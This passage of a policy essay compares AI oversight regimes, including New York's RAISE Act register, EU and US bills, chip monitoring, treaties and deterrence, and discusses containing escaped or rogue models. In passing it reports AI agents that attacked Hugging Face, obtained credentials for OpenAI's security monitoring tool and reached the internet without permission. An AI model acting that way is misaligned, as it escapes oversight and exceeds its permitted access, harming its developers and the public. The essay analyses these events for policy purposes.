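California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties on developers but does not create a register. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares SB 53 with an earlier version of New York's law. California also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue line. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if death is imminent. In the example of the developer that took nine days to recognise its own agents, the deadline would fall on day 24 in California and day 12 in New York. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

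The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model before its training is finished. The notice brings further duties, including safety tests and incident reporting, so this is not pure registration either.

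The United States briefly had a federal rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size and to share the results of their safety tests. Hadfield notes that it did not specify which tests to run. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. In one respect, the order was closer to the optimist's register than New York's law is, since officials learned about individual models while developers were still training them.

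China registers both algorithms and chatbots, according to Hadfield. She also describes a 2024 draft security standard under which an AI model would have to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list to be licensed. China's system goes beyond registration, because a developer that has to pass a test before offering its model needs permission.

These rules differ most in whether officials learn about a model before its release. The design by McKernon and colleagues would not have covered the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face. The European rule could have covered it if its training had passed the threshold and the Act applied to it. The former American rule would have covered it if it had been above the set size. New York's register would have listed OpenAI, and any mention of the model would most likely have been in the quarterly summary.

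### Six actors and New York's test

The optimist's sixth assumption is that every dangerous developer is on the register or too weak to matter. The six invented actors below show how well this assumption holds under New York's test. Each has built, or is, a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and is in use in New York. The answers follow from the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

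| Actor | Counts as a "person" in the law? | Revenue above $500 million? | On the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors and few sales | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign developer of open-weight models | Yes | Depends on its parent company | Perhaps |
| Military project | No, if a government runs it | Does not apply | No |
| Decentralised training group | Yes | No | No |
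| Escaped model | No | Does not apply | Only its developer, if large |

Only the large laboratory is certain to be on the register, and its existence was already publicly known. Registration would give officials a list of its owners and three contacts, which could save hours in an emergency.

The start-up could be just as dangerous, because a company that has raised billions from investors might train a leading model before it sells anything. It would have to report critical incidents and publish a report when it releases the model, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The earlier version of New York's law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, a test such a start-up could easily meet. The final version uses California's revenue test instead.

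The foreign developer would have to register if it belonged to a large technology group, because the group's revenue counts, but not if it were an independent company with few sales. Even if the law applied, New York would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. Someone in New York who downloads and alters the model would probably not count as a frontier developer either, because the original developer supplied nearly all the computing power. This gap matters most for dangerous changes that need little extra training, such as removing a model's safeguards.

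New York's law does not cover a government that trains its own model, because it defines a person as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. A private contractor working for the army would count as a person and would have to register if it was large enough. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the contractor's risk assessments would not have to cover what the army did with the model. Buterin would worry most about this gap.

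The decentralised group consists of volunteers who pool their computers over the internet to train a model. The law covers a "group of persons acting in concert", so the group counts as a developer, but without revenue it does not have to register. Even if it had to, there might be no office for officials to write to and nobody with authority over all the computers.

The escaped model cannot register, and its copies might run on the servers of people who have never heard of its developer. If officials know which laboratory it came from, they can call that laboratory's contacts. If they do not, a register with ten entries at least gives them a short list of companies to call. But the model's developer might not yet know that the model is its own, as happened in July.

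The test is therefore a poor match for assumption 6 as a whole, but it works better for today's strongest developers. The leading models come from large companies with enough revenue to qualify, and open-weight models trail them by about four months. The start-up gap is the easiest to close. New York could drop the revenue threshold for registration only, since filing a name, address and phone number would be a small burden even for a young company. No state could close the military gap, because a state cannot compel the federal government or a foreign army to register.

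Extending the other duties to small developers could reduce the number of rivals that the optimist relies on for containment. A threshold based on computing power is also only a rough measure of danger, because a developer could build a dangerous model just below it.

### Compliance so far

The registration deadline is 1 January 2027, so no company is late yet. The Paypers lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register, but does not name any that have registered.

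New York has only just begun to staff its oversight. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first appointment on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened. Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", so she seems open to going beyond the present law. On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

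A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks.

DIGIT must publish the names of the developers that register, without their contact details. Anyone will then be able to check whether the companies at the top of the public rankings have registered. Outsiders will learn much less about incidents, because the office's first annual report on them, due in 2028, will contain only anonymised totals.

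## What stronger controls would add and what they would cost

With a register, officials know whom to call. Under stronger controls, governments would do some of what the optimist leaves to rival developers and defenders, such as noticing a dangerous system or stopping it. These controls would also be more intrusive. Even the mildest would let outsiders read a company's files, and the strongest could put inspectors in foreign military bases.

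### Independent audits

The smallest step beyond New York's law is an outside check on whether developers keep their promises. Tam reports in *United States*, an overview of American rules on frontier AI, that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Audits mainly make it harder for a company to claim safeguards it does not have. Auditors have to read internal records and question staff, but they do not approve or stop anything, so all six assumptions behind the containment argument still have to hold.

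Annual audits are also slow. If mistakes happen evenly through the year, an annual audit finds them six months late on average, while the leading AI model usually loses its position in about seven weeks.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would shorten this delay. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's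 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he added detail on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" and that the government could block models that failed independent safety tests.

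Resident evaluators could spot a dangerous model before it left the company, so oversight would depend less on the assumption that rogue systems escalate slowly. They could examine models that the company never meant to release, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. They also have less reason than the company's own staff to play down a problem. But somebody has to act on what they find. OpenAI's staff traced the June alarm to the right cause and still let the test continue, so an evaluator who disagreed would have needed the power to stop it, or a quick way to reach an official who could.

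Stronger controls would give evaluators access to a company's most valuable secrets. An evaluator who moved from one laboratory to another could take methods along, and spies would try to get hired. The controls would also be hard to staff. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least five people once holidays and illness are included. Ten such posts at each of five companies would need at least 250 people who understand the most advanced AI. New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September.

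### Testing and approval before release

A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy. It would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's fine for failing to register. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements.

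The table compares five of the competing proposals in Congress with Anthropic's draft. It uses the sources above, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce Department asks a federal judge |
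| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Ban on release by developers that do not take part |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
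| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |

Testing before release matters most where attack is easier than defence. If a model could help people make pathogens, a government could keep it off the market while defenders prepared. But a check at release comes too late for a system that escapes during development. The SAFE AI Act deals with this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, also wants developers to report incidents after release, because testing beforehand cannot find every risk.

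Waiting for approval can weaken containment because each developer has its newest model to itself for longer, while hospitals and other defenders work with the previous one. This happens even if every model waits equally long and the lag between released models stays the same. Giving some defenders access during the review would reduce this disadvantage. The American AI Security Act allows 30 days for a review and a possible 30-day extension, and two months is longer than the leading model usually keeps its lead. The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline, so an understaffed agency might approve models by default.

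The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it could also limit the pace of development. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies set and obey limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The optimist would then rely less on the assumption that rivals stay close, because a leader held to such limits could not turn a lead of a few weeks into an overwhelming one.

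Amodei suggests a simpler control, which is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a company could build each new model in three months with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait would double the time between models to about six months, unless staff could do much of the work with an older model in the meantime.

### Monitoring built into chips

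Rules for developers miss those who stay hidden. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. A government that knew where the chips were and how they were being used would not have to rely on every dangerous developer to register. It could find the start-ups with few sales and the foreign laboratories that New York's register leaves out.

*Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers attaching a small extra processor to each AI chip. The processor would produce evidence that outsiders could check about what the chip had done, and could also enforce rules about what the chip does next. Rival countries would need to trust the device, so an international body would have to agree on the design, keep a register of chip factories and data centres, and station staff from each bloc in the factories. If the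 blocs could not agree on one design, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two disagreed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody has tampered with n devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and 10 per cent for 100, but only 0.1 per cent for a single device. Sampling therefore works best against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It is weak against somebody trying to copy a powerful model out of protected hardware, since one compromised device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, random allocation of chips to customers, and searches by national intelligence agencies.

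Such a system is far from today's controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It announced this after allegations that a large customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks they may succeed before the new Congress meets in January.

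### A treaty that limits training

Monitored chips would make it possible to check compliance with an international agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones and let other states verify that they had done so. People could keep using existing AI systems. Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to monitor than use, since a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

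If the treaty worked, nobody would build a system that rivals had to contain, so it would not matter how far behind those rivals were or how trustworthy their AIs were. Governments would instead have to assume that they could detect violations and would punish them. Barnett thinks enforcement might take military force in extreme cases.

The treaty would also affect research. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. If the treaty's limit started at 10²⁶ operations, states would have to lower it after two years to about 10²⁵ on the slowest estimate, or about 3 × 10²² on the fastest, to keep the same ability out of reach. A limit that low would cover far more laboratories. Barnett therefore expects that any pause longer than a few months would need restrictions on research that makes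 AI more capable, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers.

Governments may refuse to let rivals inspect their military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspection of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Vitalik Buterin adds that much of the secure hardware needed to verify a treaty would also help defend against cyberattacks, so some of the spending on it would be worthwhile even if the talks failed.

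### The case for fewer strong actors

Critics argue that each capable developer, which the optimist counts as protection, is also a possible source of catastrophe. Suppose that each holder of an AI able to design a devastating pathogen independently has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using it that way. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 1 per cent with ten holders and about 39 per cent with 500.

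In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept a balance of power between a few states but not the spread of dangerous capabilities to everybody else. They expect states to deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to use AI to gain control over the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from a covert cyberattack on the training run to a missile strike on the data centre.

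This changes the contest that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled, in which a rival can do nothing until its own AI is ready. Ordinary hackers or missiles could stop the leader while it was still training, so a long lag would be less dangerous. But a state has to know when to strike. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to be open about their data centres and to tell one another in advance how they would respond to a threat. They also want data centres built far from cities, which shows that the responses they have in mind include physical attacks.

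Threats of this kind do not work on terrorists, so the strategy also includes keeping dangerous capabilities from them. Governments would track chips, protect model weights from theft and encourage companies to block malicious users. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight models make misuse easier.

People who want powerful AI to stay widely available could try to control the materials for weapons instead. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens. Some critics reply that this could be more invasive than restricting AI. If an AI could design a weapon that any well-equipped laboratory could make from common materials, the police would have to watch every laboratory and supplier, including hidden ones. Restricting the few organisations that can build such an AI would then intrude on far fewer people.

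The strength of this argument depends on the weapon. Screening orders is a modest burden if only a few firms can make a vital ingredient. Restricting AI also gets more invasive over time, because a government has to watch more organisations as training gets cheaper. The critics' better point is that the most dangerous capabilities would have to stay restricted until defences were in place, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded and even a perfect defence takes time to install.

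### What a single project would put at risk

The strongest control would be a single national or international project with a ban on all rivals. This would remove the need to assume that rivals stay close and that their AIs are trustworthy. But the project would need wide surveillance powers to find anyone who broke the ban. Even the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Department of Energy to prepare options that include nationalisation if tests suggested that superintelligence was likely.

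Buterin objects that if a single dominant project built a misaligned AI, nobody else would have comparable systems to resist it. He adds that political pressure would probably tie the project closely to the military, which could make alignment harder.

An AI could also turn the surveillance system against the people who built it. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems in July obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Aarne and Petrie similarly warn that a hidden flaw in the part that authorises chips could let one bloc restrict the other's computers. Buterin therefore wants more effort put into direct protections such as cleaner air and safer software, which cannot easily be turned against people.

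Rival countries could also see a state's project as an attempt to dominate them, even if the state described it as a safety measure, and arm themselves in response. Under the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, they would have strong reason to sabotage the project. It would be safe from such attacks only if the major powers shared control of it, which would take at least as much trust as a treaty.

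### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a middle course in which the law regulates a company's whole conduct instead of requiring approval for each model. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a careless firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A model's safety is weak evidence that its developer checks new employees properly or guards its research secrets.

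Rules tied to model size also go out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was much smaller than many leading models but better at coding and mathematics, and it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold. The computing power used in training is hard to measure too. A law would have to say whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

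Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which would catch the start-up that New York's revenue test misses. Anthropic's proposed framework combines the two tests, with a threshold of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Neither test would catch a cheap model trained by an unknown group, so governments would still need other ways to find it.

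Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes one of the heaviest controls. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need it from a new federal authority. Jayapal would also bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which could stop a cloud company from cutting off rivals that rent its computers. Her plan might preserve competition among today's developers while making it much harder for new ones to start.

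### What companies and governments asked for in 2026

American policy still relies on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government early access to their models, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. At the end of September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits and stronger internal controls.

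At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories set deadlines of 31 December for hiring external auditors and 31 January 2027 for adopting minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body. The companies could therefore help write the standards that auditors use to judge them.

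Some developers now also ask for binding rules. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety regulation. Amodei's November outline is tougher than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, although he still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is almost as long as the typical lead over rivals, so a company that slows down alone risks losing its position.

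Others think this falls far short. Common Dreams reports continuing warnings from AI company employees who fear the newest models are becoming too powerful to control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, but not enough seats to pass AI laws on their own. They will have 56 of the 100 senators, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require and eleven to override a presidential veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

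### Registering now and tightening later

One compromise is to register developers now and add stronger controls if the evidence calls for them. This avoids burdening small companies because of a risk that may never appear, but it works only if the warning comes while governments can still impose those controls.

Barnett doubts that it will, because he thinks some changes are almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting such a model would not undo the change, because its developer could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may recognise the limit only after passing it.

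Laws also take time to work. METR's review of Anthropic's models appeared almost four months after the date by which the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. If Congress then took six months to pass a law, which would be quick, and the law came into force 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, the control would begin about 28 months after that date. On Barnett's slowest estimate of progress, the computing power needed to train a given model would by then have fallen to about a thirteenth of its original level.

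Barnett proposes building the means of control before anyone decides to use them. He wants governments to track AI chips, develop ways of monitoring them, and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. A register of company names would be a small part of this. He also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. The drawback is that a hospital or a small country would then depend on a few suppliers for its defences, and Buterin's plans for locally run protection would be harder to carry out.

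The incidents of 2026 have so far made AI restrictions easier to pass, and Congress is considering stronger bills than before. This partly contradicts Barnett, who fears that restrictions will become harder to pass as companies gain influence and people come to depend on AI. A public warning can make governments more willing to act, but this requires an accident serious enough to frighten people and mild enough to leave them time to respond.

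Legislators could save time by passing the stronger powers now and stating what would bring them into force. The SAFE AI Act partly does this, since the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law. Choosing the trigger is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applies only when a developer finds a dangerous property in its model, the developer has a reason not to look. A trigger based on the share of research that a company's AI leads would have the same problem if the company measures that share itself, as Anthropic does.

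Events that leave traces outside the model's test results, such as an AI reaching the internet without permission, would be harder to overlook. A trigger based on such events would have gone off about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the model involved was far from able to take over anything. Officials would then have had to decide whether to halt one test, one company or the whole industry.
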